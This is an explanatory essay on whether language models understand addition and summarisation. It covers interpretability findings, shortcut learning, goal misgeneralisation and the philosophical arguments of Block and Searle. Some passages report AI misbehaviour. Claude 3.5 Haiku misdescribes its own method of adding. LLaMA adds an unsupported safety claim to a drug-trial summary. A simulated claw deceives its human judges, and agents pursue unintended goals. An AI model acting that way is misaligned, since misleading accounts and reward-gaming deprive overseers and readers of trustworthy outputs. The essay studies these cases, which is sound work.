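# Do AI systems understand arithmetic and summarisation, or only approximate the outputs they were trained to give?

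## What is the dispute about?

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text and then usually train further to follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people use them to do arithmetic and summarise documents. Researchers disagree about whether the models understand either task. Critics hold that a model only approximates the outputs that its training rewarded. Their opponents hold that some tasks are hard to do well by approximation alone, so a model that does them well must have learned something like the idea behind them. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

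Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, for the sum 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But when they traced the computation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), they found that one group of internal parts estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit.

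The model gave the right answer but described its method incorrectly. The right answer shows that the network has some way of getting from this pair of numbers to their sum. It doesn't show whether the network uses a stored fact, the school method or a procedure that nobody teaches, or whether the same process would work for another pair. The model's own explanation can't settle this because, as Lindsey and colleagues point out, a model learns to explain by simulating the explanations in its training text, and it learns to add by a different process.

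Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts. One original reported a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. It concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg improved blood-sugar control more than a placebo did over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but did not change their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, wrote that dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood-sugar control in such patients. The summary omits the dose, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and adds a claim about safety that the conclusion did not make.

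Is that a right answer? The drug, the disease, the patients and the direction of the effect are all correct, and plenty of readers would accept the sentence. A doctor who wants to prescribe the drug for two years might not. Another summary by the same model is harder still to mark. The source reported that, after hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis, patients on aspirin had more blood clots within 90 days than patients on enoxaparin, another anti-clotting drug. The model wrote that the study suggests enoxaparin prevents such clots better than aspirin. To get there it had to turn the comparison round, which it did correctly, and on the way it dropped the 90 days and the osteoarthritis. (Models differed a good deal in this. The summaries from Claude models were not significantly broader than the originals.)

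Everyone agrees that the model's sum is right, so the argument is about how it got the answer, but people can disagree about whether its summary is right.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, use the term "indifferentists" for people who think it doesn't matter whether a model understands so long as its outputs are good enough. They respond with the example of a doctor who consults a model about a perplexing patient. She consults it because the case is unusual, so the model's record on ordinary cases is of little help. She needs to know whether whatever produced the earlier successes will also work on this case. A person who relies on a summary of a study is in much the same position, since she can't check the summary without reading the study herself.

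### How developers build a language model

Before a model processes any text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a group of up to three digits. The cuts often don't match units of meaning. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and gives the model the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). Similarly, a tokenizer that cuts numbers into threes from the left turns 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, whereas a person would group the digits as 1,234,567.

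The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another, so "bat" can lose its associations with animals if "baseball" came earlier. Other layers process each position separately. At the end, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the network over enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet. A language model assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying its successive predictions:

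P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

Here w₁ to wₖ are the tokens, and the vertical bar means "given". At each position, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how to adjust the network's billions of parameters to reduce the penalty a little, and the process repeats.

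Training treats arithmetic like any other text. If a web page contains "36 + 59 = 95", training adjusts the network to give "95" a higher probability after "36 + 59 =", just as it raises the probability of "sat" after "the cat". If the page gives a wrong answer, training makes the network more likely to produce that wrong answer.

A pretrained network is good at continuing documents, but most people want it to do something else. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples that each pair an instruction with a good response. Some of these sets contain step-by-step solutions to mathematics and science problems.

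The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For conversation, advice and summaries, the scores are usually based on human preferences. People rate or compare outputs, and developers train a second network (the reward model) to predict those preferences. They then adjust the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. In some training pipelines, another language model replaces the human raters. For mathematics and code, a program can check whether the answer is correct or the code runs. As van Duijn and colleagues describe it, the checker returns +1 or −1, and a common method draws several answers to the same question and reinforces the ones that did better than the rest. The checker assesses only the result, so the steps that led to it are reinforced only because the result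 was right.

A model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. It can therefore use its own output as scratch paper, for example by writing down the carried 1 in a sum. Developers call these intermediate steps a chain of thought, and they now train models to produce long ones before answering. This complicates testing, because a model may work quite differently when it writes out the columns of a sum than when it has to answer at once, and evidence about one case may not apply to the other.

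The other habit is calling on tools. Developers wrap the model in ordinary software, which van Duijn and colleagues call a harness. When the model writes a request for a calculator or a few lines of code, the harness runs it and pastes the result back into the text. If such a system multiplies two twenty-digit numbers correctly, the model's own contribution was to recognise that the question called for multiplication and which numbers to multiply. That may even be most of what people want from arithmetic. Some philosophers go further and count a notebook that a person reliably consults as part of that person's thinking. By the same reasoning, the calculator would be part of the system that understands. But a teacher who wants to know whether a pupil can multiply takes the calculator away, and a claim about understanding has to specify whether it concerns the bare model or the model with its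 tools.

### The argument and the reply

The sceptical argument starts from the fact that training scores outputs. On any finite set of cases, many different inner procedures would produce the same outputs and so get the same score. For example, a procedure that adds column by column but drops any carry out of the hundreds gets every sum of two numbers below 500 right, but returns 200 for 600 + 600. If training had used only the smaller numbers, this procedure would have scored as well as real addition. A system can therefore learn a procedure that gives the right outputs in training without having the concept, just as a dog can bark four times on cue without having the idea of four. Queloz and Beckmann make the same point about medicine, where a score of 95% on a test of diagnosis is compatible with heavy reliance on shortcuts and superficial cues.

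A stronger version of the view makes a claim about what models are, not just about what training guarantees. Emily Bender and colleagues called them "stochastic parrots" in 2021, meaning that they join up bits of language by probability without reference to meaning. Evidence from inside the networks has weakened this stronger version. *Othello-GPT*, a small network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, learned to keep track of the board, and when researchers altered that internal board, the predicted moves changed to match. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) cites work of this kind as having weakened the "blind correlation" reading of language models. This evidence doesn't weaken the modest version, because a network trained on other data might not have learned to track the board.

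The opposing view is that predicting well can require the concept. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, and no body of text contains more than a tiny fraction of them. A network that gave the right sum for nearly all such pairs could not be looking them up, so it would have to be computing something very close to addition. The simplicity of the training target does not count against this view, because a simple target can lead to complicated ways of meeting it. Keller and Eisenmann compare training with evolution, which selects only for survival and reproduction but has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds.

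The two arguments support different claims, that the procedure *need* not be the concept and that prediction *can* require the concept. Both claims are true and they are compatible, but they leave open which procedure training has installed in a particular model for a particular task. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of its own research, describes models as learning their own strategies during training, in a form their developers cannot read. Because nobody wrote the procedure into the program, finding out what it is takes experiments.

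### Why addition and summarisation make a useful pair

Addition is well suited to such experiments because every sum has one right answer, which doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. Testers can generate an endless supply of new sums, make them longer than any in the training text, and mark them automatically. New sums are important because developers train models on so much of the internet that the training data may already include a published test's questions and answers. Developers can also mark sums automatically during training, which lets them reward correctness directly, at least for the sums they include. The model may still learn a procedure that gives right answers for the kinds of sums that were checked and wrong answers for others.

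A text has no single correct summary. Two good summaries of the same clinical trial may hardly share a sentence if one is for a cardiologist and the other for a patient, so a person or a program has to judge them. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had three models each summarise 200 clinical trials for three audiences (healthcare providers, patients and payers), and scored the 1,800 summaries with another neural network, which estimates whether one text follows from another. Claims without support in the source were the most common fault in all three models. That result depends in part on how good the scoring network is, whereas the answer to 36 + 59 can be checked directly.

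The same worry applies during training, where more is at stake. If raters like confident, widely applicable statements, a reward model will learn to score them highly, and the language model will learn to produce them. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that this may be why many newer models overstate findings. They did not test this explanation, but it shows how a model learning to summarise, unlike one learning to add, can do exactly what raters reward on every kind of document they looked at and still learn the wrong thing.

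The contrast is not perfect, because parts of a summary are nearly as checkable as a sum. The dulaglutide trial lasted 26 weeks, so a summary that said it lasted a year would be false. Choosing what to keep takes judgement, but checking whether the source supports a given statement mostly doesn't. A faithful summary, one that states only what its source supports, is therefore an ideal that testers can at least approach. Arithmetic also takes on some of the untidiness of language when a sum is part of a story about apples or invoices.

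### Consciousness is a separate question

Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish whether a system understands from whether it is conscious or sentient, two questions people often confuse. A system is conscious, in the sense philosophers most often argue about, if there is something it is like to be that system. It is sentient if its experience can be pleasant or unpleasant. A system could in principle find its way around or judge what it knows without being either. Conversely, most animals plausibly feel pain, even though they do poorly on tests of what they know about their own knowledge.

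Someone may therefore consistently hold that a system understands addition but feels nothing. Someone else may think that understanding requires experience. On that view, if models lack experience, even one that never made a mistake in a sum or a summary would understand no more than a bad one does, and no test of either task could bear on the answer.

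## Why might training on outputs produce a distorted copy of a concept?

The sceptical argument about sums and summaries is one case of a general argument about learning from scores. The same argument applies to image classifiers, game-playing agents and schoolchildren. It has five premises:

1. Training changes a model only through its score on a target.
2. Many different procedures score equally well on the training cases.
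3. The search for a high score tends to end at a procedure that is easy to reach, whether or not the trainers intended it.
4. Such a procedure departs from the concept on other cases.
5. A system that has only such a procedure lacks the concept.

If all five premises hold, a high score on familiar cases is weak evidence that a model has the concept. It doesn't follow that any particular model lacks the concept, because the third premise only describes a tendency.

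Different authors supply the premises, and most of them were writing about something other than sums or summaries. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, a paper from the AI company DeepMind, give the first two in mathematical form. A network could come to compute any of a large family of functions, and training selects among them by a score s on the training data D. Trouble is possible whenever the family contains two functions, f₁ and f₂, such that

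s(f₁, D) and s(f₂, D) are both high, but f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x) for some inputs x outside D.

For example, f₁ might be addition and f₂ addition that drops any carry out of the hundreds. If the training set contains only numbers below 500, both functions fit it. Which one the network learns then depends on chance, such as the random starting values of its parameters, and on its inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make some functions easier to learn than others.

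The third and fourth premises come from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines a shortcut as a rule that works on new cases of the same kind as the training cases but fails on cases that differ systematically. In the paper's toy example, a network had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules would have worked: judging by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to judge by position, and it did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes.

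The clearest source for the fifth premise is *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973). Erlwanger concluded from interviews with one child that mastery of a skill, as tests measure it, does not imply understanding.

### Classifiers that learned the background

The best-known illustration is a classifier that learned to recognise snow instead of huskies. People tend to tell it as the story of an accident, but the researchers built the fault in. For *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) they picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs the classifier answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. (So snow meant wolf, which retellings often reverse.)

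To test whether people would notice, the researchers showed ten of the classifier's answers, eight of them right, to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and only 12 mentioned the snow as something it might be using. The researchers then showed them which part of each picture had driven the answer. After that, three students trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow.

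The experiment shows that people who know what shortcuts are can still miss one. It can't show how often training produces one without anyone arranging it. Another result in the same paper is better evidence on that point. A program that sorted posts from internet newsgroups scored 94.0% on held-out posts from the same collection and 57.3% on a separate set of texts about religion. The researchers then removed by hand many of the features that did not carry over to new text, and retrained the program. Its score fell to 88.6% on the original collection and rose to 69.0% on the separate set. Anyone choosing between the two versions by their scores on the original collection would have picked the one that did worse on the separate set.

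Geirhos and colleagues describe a medical case of the same kind. A network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

### An agent that followed a bad guide

Shah and colleagues studied an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world full of obstacles. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order without being told what that order was. It gained reward for reaching the correct next sphere and lost reward for reaching a wrong one. During training, its partner was a simple program that always visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it closely.

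The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe its running reward. The scoring had been correct throughout, but while the partner was reliable, following it earned the same reward as visiting the spheres in the right order.

The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in a new setting the system still behaves competently, but in a way that fits an unintended goal. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was an ordinary failure because the agent no longer behaved competently. The definition concerns only behaviour and doesn't assume that the agent has anything like a desire.

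### Benny

Erlwanger's pupil, twelve-year-old Benny, had used a self-paced mathematics course called Individually Prescribed Instruction since second grade. Pupils worked through exercise sheets alone, an aide marked their answers against a key, and a score of 80% let them move on to the next skill. Benny was among the fastest in his class, and his teacher thought he was one of her best mathematics pupils.

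Erlwanger asked Benny to write 2/10 as a decimal, and he wrote 1.2. To convert a fraction, Benny added the top number to the bottom one and then decided where to put the point, so 5/10 became 1.5 and 400/400 became 8.00. He knew that 4/11 and 11/4 both came to 1.5 by this method, and it didn't bother him.

To add or multiply decimals, he ignored the points, worked with whole numbers, and then gave the answer as many decimal places as the numbers in the question had in total. This rule is correct for multiplication, so he got 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 and 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024. But he also used it for addition, and got 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.07. If he had been tested only on multiplication, he would have got full marks and nobody would have seen from his answers that anything was wrong.

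Benny got through the other tests by looking for a pattern in the key's answers whenever he scored below 80%, then changing his own to fit. The key also misled him because it allowed only one form of each answer. If it listed 1/2, then 2/4 was marked wrong, though Benny knew the two are equal. He inferred that right answers were often marked wrong, so when his wrong answers were marked wrong, he took them for right answers in another form. He told Erlwanger that finding the answers was "like a wild goose chase".

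Erlwanger blamed a testing programme that rewarded correct answers however the pupil had obtained them, but he studied only one boy and had no comparison group. Unlike a network, Benny could see the answer key and edit his answers afterwards, so his pass marks overstated how well his rules worked. The second premise, however, concerns procedures that do give the right outputs in training. Benny's decimal rule is one of these as long as the sheet contains only multiplication.

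### How much does the score leave open?

Almost by definition, training works only through a score, but the score can cover more than final answers. Pretraining scores every token, including the written steps of a worked solution. Developers can also rule out some procedures without changing the training target. For example, Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, could not have learned the position rule for stars and moons.

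A separate problem arises when the score is wrong. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) describe an experiment in which human judges rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The system learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball, and the judges gave it high marks. More training cases of the same kind would not have helped, because the judges would have made the same mistake on each. Reward models for summaries are vulnerable to this fault. A program that checks sums is much less vulnerable, and for arithmetic the main worry is the one about f₁ and f₂.

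That worry shrinks as the training cases become more varied. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned points for collecting apples and lost them when a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters nearby. In 200-step tests, they kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

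Variety helps with arithmetic in the same way, but only up to a point. On random pairs of numbers below 1,000, the procedure that drops a carry out of the hundreds fails about half the time, so ten such sums would expose it with a probability of about 99.9%. But another procedure might fail only when a carry has to pass through at least five consecutive columns whose digits each add up to nine, which happens in fewer than one in 40,000 random pairs of ten-digit numbers. This fault would barely affect the score, so training would do little to correct it.

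### Is the easy procedure usually the wrong one?

The easy rule was wrong in the stars-and-moons example, but it need not be wrong in other cases. A network can store the answers to a few hundred sums, but for many millions, a general procedure takes up far less room than a list of answers and may therefore be easier to learn.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein, who defend the view that language models represent the world, cite evidence that networks can learn general methods rather than only memorise answers. One small network first memorised its sums and later replaced the memorised answers with a general method. They also cite a test of Othello-GPT, the network that learned to track the board from lists of moves. A game of Othello can open with any of four moves. Researchers left every game with one of those openings out of the training data,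 and the network did equally well on the games it hadn't seen, which it could not have done by memorising games.

Later researchers suggested that Othello-GPT uses thousands of separate rules to get from the board position to the next move, where a person would use a few principles. If that is right, the network has a general method for tracking the pieces but a patchwork of rules for choosing moves, so whether it learned the easy procedure or the intended one depends on the part of the task.

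I would expect — no general law decides this, and the two tasks differ.

Addition has a short general procedure, so with enough varied sums, the intended solution may also be the easiest to learn. But nobody can write down the intended procedure for a good summary. Geirhos and colleagues observe that people mostly can't formalise the solution they want for complex problems, and that which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". A crude rule, such as keeping the main finding and dropping the qualifications, could satisfy many readers for a long time.

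Pretraining gives another reason to doubt that training produces a distorted copy of a concept. By the time developers start to reward a language model's answers, it has already processed an enormous amount of human writing. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic, argues that models therefore need to grasp concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early. If so, later training starts close to the human concept and may reach it easily.

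Pretraining is also training on outputs, so the five premises apply to it too, but the premise about many equally good procedures is weaker there. A shortcut for "honest" would have to work in novels, court reports and arguments on internet forums, which is a much harder test than 20 photographs of dogs and wolves. Pretraining may help less with long sums than with everyday words, because people seldom write long sums out.

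A procedure that matched addition on every input would be a correct way of adding. If a procedure departs from addition on some inputs, how much the errors matter depends on how often they occur and whether anyone encounters them. Carlsmith notes that image classifiers fail on doctored pictures that would not fool a person, but may still be reliable enough for real use, even on unfamiliar images. The newsgroup program's accuracy, however, fell from 94.0% to 57.3%. The size of the gap therefore has to be measured by testing the particular system on the particular task.

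### Does a procedure shaped by a score fall short of the concept?

Critics of language models often argue more directly for the fifth premise, saying that because developers trained the model only to predict the next word, predicting words is all it does. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a training objective doesn't determine how the model meets it. Some understanding of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook, so training could favour a network that developed that understanding.

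This reply doesn't refute the fifth premise, which is about a system that has *only* a flawed procedure, but it removes the usual reason for assuming that language models are such systems.

Human abilities also grew out of proxies. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction, and understanding fractions didn't help them reproduce. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds that a child learns to add partly because only addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is", though the essay acknowledges that this is oversimplified. If developing an ability through a proxy ruled out having the concept, nobody would have the concept of addition. A procedure's history gives some evidence about what it is likely to be, but whether it amounts to the concept depends on what it does now.

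Benny's case also suggests that "lacks the concept" is too blunt a description. He knew that a half and a quarter make three quarters, and that two quarters of a dollar are 50 cents. Erlwanger gave him remedial lessons twice a week for eight weeks, but five weeks later Benny still said that 0.3 + 0.4 was 0.07, while giving 0.7 for 3/10 + 4/10. Working with a tape measure did unsettle him. He was 157.5 cm tall and his friend was 145.5 cm. He knew that together they came to 303.0 cm, but his rule for written sums gave 30.30, so he set out to find an explanation. He had a sound idea of adding lengths and a false rule for adding decimals, and until then he had had little reason to compare them. A model could similarly have a good procedure for some forms of a problem and a bad one for others.

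### Distorted goals and distorted concepts

The argument from proxies is better known as a warning about what advanced AI systems will want. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their main analogy is with evolution. Early humans who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but evolution gave them a liking for sweetness rather than for energy itself. Their descendants invented sucralose, which satisfies that liking but supplies no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to shape an AI system's drives just as indirectly, and they conclude that those drives will almost certainly diverge from human well-being once the system operates outside its training environment.

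People who put sucralose in their coffee know that it has no calories, and many choose it for that reason. They understand nourishment correctly, but their appetite has diverged from what evolution selected for. Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly about goals, and their conclusion could be true even of a system with flawless concepts. The snow classifier had practically no goals, but its category of "wolf" was wrong.

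One of Shah and colleagues' experiments shows how easily an observer could confuse the two. They gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it had to evaluate expressions such as j + o − 6 by first asking the user for the value of each letter. Every example had exactly two unknown letters. The model coped well with one unknown or three. When the expression was 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and once the user had replied "6" it gave the answer 8. The question sounds like a failure to understand numbers, but the addition was right. What had gone wrong was that the model behaved as if it had to ask something before it answered. (The examples were part of the prompt and changed none of the model's parameters, so this is a close relative of training and not a case of it.)

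The two faults also need different remedies. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent that was rewarded for opening boxes, each of which used up a key. In training, there were more boxes than keys. When the researchers provided more keys than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. Making this agent more capable would only help it collect useless keys faster, whereas an agent that can't find its way around does need greater capability.

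Carlsmith makes his point about early concepts in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. He argues that natural selection could not have aimed human motives directly at genetic fitness, because until recently no human had the concept. Language models, by contrast, plausibly have concepts like honesty well before training ends, which makes it more likely that those concepts will shape their motives. He adds that researchers who look inside models often find representations that people can recognise, though he warns that this evidence has serious selection effects. He also concedes that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it, and he thinks it quite plausible that current systems have strange motives.

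That concession supports the view that the models understand, since a genie that ignores what its master meant has still understood him. Someone could accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about drives and still hold that language models understand addition.

In summaries, it is harder to tell a fault in the model's grasp of the text from a fault in what training pushed it to write, because both can produce the same summary. When LLaMA turned a 26-week trial of dulaglutide into a general claim that the drug is safe and effective, it may have failed to register the limits of the trial. Or it may have registered them and left them out because training had rewarded broad, confident sentences.

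## What would count as understanding addition, or a text?

LLaMA's summary of the dulaglutide trial left out the 26 weeks. Whether that shows a failure to understand the trial depends on what it means to understand one, which philosophers and psychologists disagree about. Machines count as understanding under some of their accounts but not others, and the same is true of some people.

### A machine that looks everything up

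On the simplest account, understanding something means giving the right responses about it. One of the best-known objections is based on a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anybody types, but the same objection applies to this account of understanding.

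Block imagined programmers listing every conversation that people could type in an hour and keeping those in which one party always replies sensibly. The list is finite because English has a finite number of words. When a judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B, C and types its fourth sentence. It can continue like this for the whole hour. Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because anything clever in its replies, such as a pun, was thought of by the programmers.

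Nobody could build this machine, because by Block's rough count an hour's conversation allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of sentences, more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that a claim about what intelligence *is* fails if an unintelligent machine could conceivably satisfy it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows this.

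The machine is easy to build for addition. A table of every sum of two numbers below 1,000 has a million entries and takes up about two megabytes, roughly as much as one photograph on a phone. The table is always correct within its range, but it has no entry for 1,000 + 1. Its entries are also independent, so if somebody changed the entry for 36 + 59 to 12, the entry for 59 + 36 would still be 95.

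Someone who cares only about good outputs could be content with the table of sums, as long as nobody needed to add numbers larger than it covers. Anyone who thinks understanding takes more than good outputs has to explain what the table lacks.

### Links and abilities

The most common answer is that the table lacks connections. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, find broad agreement among philosophers that understanding a subject means grasping how its parts are related. They cite Jonathan Kvanvig, who describes understanding as grasping the explanatory and conceptual links between items of information. Understanding the word "bachelor", for example, requires connecting it to "man" and "unmarried". Similarly, someone who understands addition connects 36 + 59 with 59 + 36, which the table does not do.

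But "grasping" is a metaphor. In *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, Grimm (2005) complained that philosophers usually leave what grasping involves "to the imagination". He proposed starting from the why-questions that make people look for understanding. For a sum, such a question might be why we carry a 1 into the next column.

Alison Hills replaces the metaphor with a set of abilities. Somebody who understands why something is true can follow an explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can also work out the conclusion from the reason, and do the same in a similar case. The similar case is important because a pupil can memorise a correct explanation without understanding it. A pupil who recites "ten ones make one ten" may not be able to add 2 hours 45 minutes to 1 hour 30 minutes, where the carry comes at sixty. If she gets 4 hours 15 minutes without having learned a separate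 rule for clocks, she probably understands what carrying is for.

For addition, it is fairly easy to say what the abilities are. Someone who understands that 36 + 59 = 95 can:

- swap the terms, and see that 59 + 36 is also 95 without working it out again;
- estimate, and see that the answer must be a little under 100, so that 815 (which a child gets by writing 8 and 15 side by side) can't be right;
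- invert the sum, and see that 95 − 59 is 36;
- extend the method to numbers of four digits or forty, given paper and patience;
- say why carrying works.

The last of these takes one line of algebra:

36 + 59 = (3 + 5) × 10 + (6 + 9) = 8 × 10 + 15 = 9 × 10 + 5

The fifteen ones are one ten and five ones, so ten of them can move to the tens column without changing the total.

A person can have some of these abilities without the others. Benny, the boy who thought 0.3 + 0.4 was 0.07, had a method he could extend to decimals of any length. He could have caught the mistake by estimating, since 0.07 is smaller than either number he was adding. The ability to extend a method is also hard to test conclusively because, as the philosopher Saul Kripke argued, any finite set of correct sums fits more than one rule. It therefore makes sense to treat understanding addition as a matter of degree and ask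 which of the abilities someone has.

### From sentences to a situation

Walter Kintsch and Teun van Dijk offered something similar for texts in 1978. *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production* breaks a text down into propositions, which are roughly its single claims, and describes three rules by which readers reduce them to a gist. Readers may *delete* a proposition that they don't need for interpreting later ones. They may *generalise*, replacing several propositions with one that covers them all. They may also *construct* a new proposition, replacing a series of facts with the larger event they normally belong to, so that checking in, boarding and taking off become "she flew". Readers can apply the rules again to get a shorter gist. Their goals determine what is relevant, so a doctor and a patient could apply the same rules to a report of the same trial and get different gists.

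*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) contains a story that illustrates the rules, though Searle used it for another purpose. A man orders a hamburger in a restaurant. It arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. One possible gist is that a man walked out of a restaurant because his food was burnt. Deletion removes the tip, generalisation turns the hamburger into food, and construction combines several smaller events into "walked out of a restaurant".

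When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, readers answer no, although the story doesn't state this. To answer, a reader needs a record of the sentences and also some idea of what happened in the restaurant, which van Dijk and Kintsch later called a situation model. In Searle's second version of the story, the hamburger pleases the man and he leaves a large tip, and readers answer that he did eat it. This is a changed case of the kind Hills has in mind, and a reader who had only memorised the first answer would get it wrong.

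The situation model also helps a reader apply the rules properly. The rule for deletion seems to allow a summariser to drop the 26 weeks if no later sentence in the report depends on them. But a reader who has the trial in mind knows that the comparison with the placebo covers only those weeks, and a doctor might want to prescribe the drug for longer. LLaMA's other change is harder to excuse, because no rule for deleting, generalising or constructing allows a summariser to add that the drug is safe when the conclusion doesn't mention safety.

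### Searle's room

The hamburger stories come from Searle's account of a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale. The program used a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants and could answer questions about details the story didn't include. Some researchers took this to mean that the machine literally understood the story, and Searle set out to show that it didn't.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols to other symbols by their shapes. Unknown to him, they call the batches a script, a story and questions, and call the symbols he passes back answers. With good enough rules, nobody could tell his answers from those of a native speaker. But he still understands no Chinese, and a computer following the same rules has nothing that he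 lacks. He concludes that the computer's understanding is zero, rather than partial like his own understanding of German.

Searle's argument goes further than Block's because it applies to every program, however sophisticated. A person could follow the rules of any program without understanding what the symbols mean. Block thought one kind of process, looking up stored replies, was unintelligent, but he allowed that people might one day build an intelligent machine with mechanisms for learning and solving problems. If Searle is right, no procedure that researchers could find inside a language model would show that it understands.

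Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines. He thinks brains produce understanding through their physical and chemical powers, while a program only manipulates symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes his narrow conclusion, that programming a computer can't produce real understanding of language, from a broader one, that human minds aren't computational systems. Only the narrow conclusion matters for whether an AI system understands addition or a text.

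The best-known objection, the systems reply, holds that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also contains the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Some defenders of the reply say that such a man contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle objects that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one has only rules about which squiggle follows which. He adds that the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it turns the right inputs into the right outputs. On that basis, he says, his stomach would understand too, since at some level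 of description it also processes information.

Searle's example of the man who memorises the rules is less decisive than he thought, because the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that no part of him understands it. Most people's brains judge distance from the small differences between the images in their two eyes, though few people could do the geometry. But Searle is right that good answers alone don't show that a part of the man understands, because Block's table would also give good answers. A better reason to think so would have to come from what the rules do. One rule book might be a list of stored replies, while another might have rules for keeping track of who ordered what and whether he ate it. Searle regards this difference as irrelevant, but anyone who accepts an account of understanding based on connections or abilities has to disagree.

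What the symbols are about also matters. Suppose the people outside give Searle ten unfamiliar shapes and the rules for adding numbers written in them. After an afternoon he would probably notice that one shape never changes what he adds it to, and he might work out the rest and realise that he was doing addition. It is much less clear how he could ever discover in the original room that a certain character means "hamburger".

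### The octopus and the coconut

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue explicitly that understanding language requires contact with the world. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on text has access only to the expressions, so it can't learn the relation.

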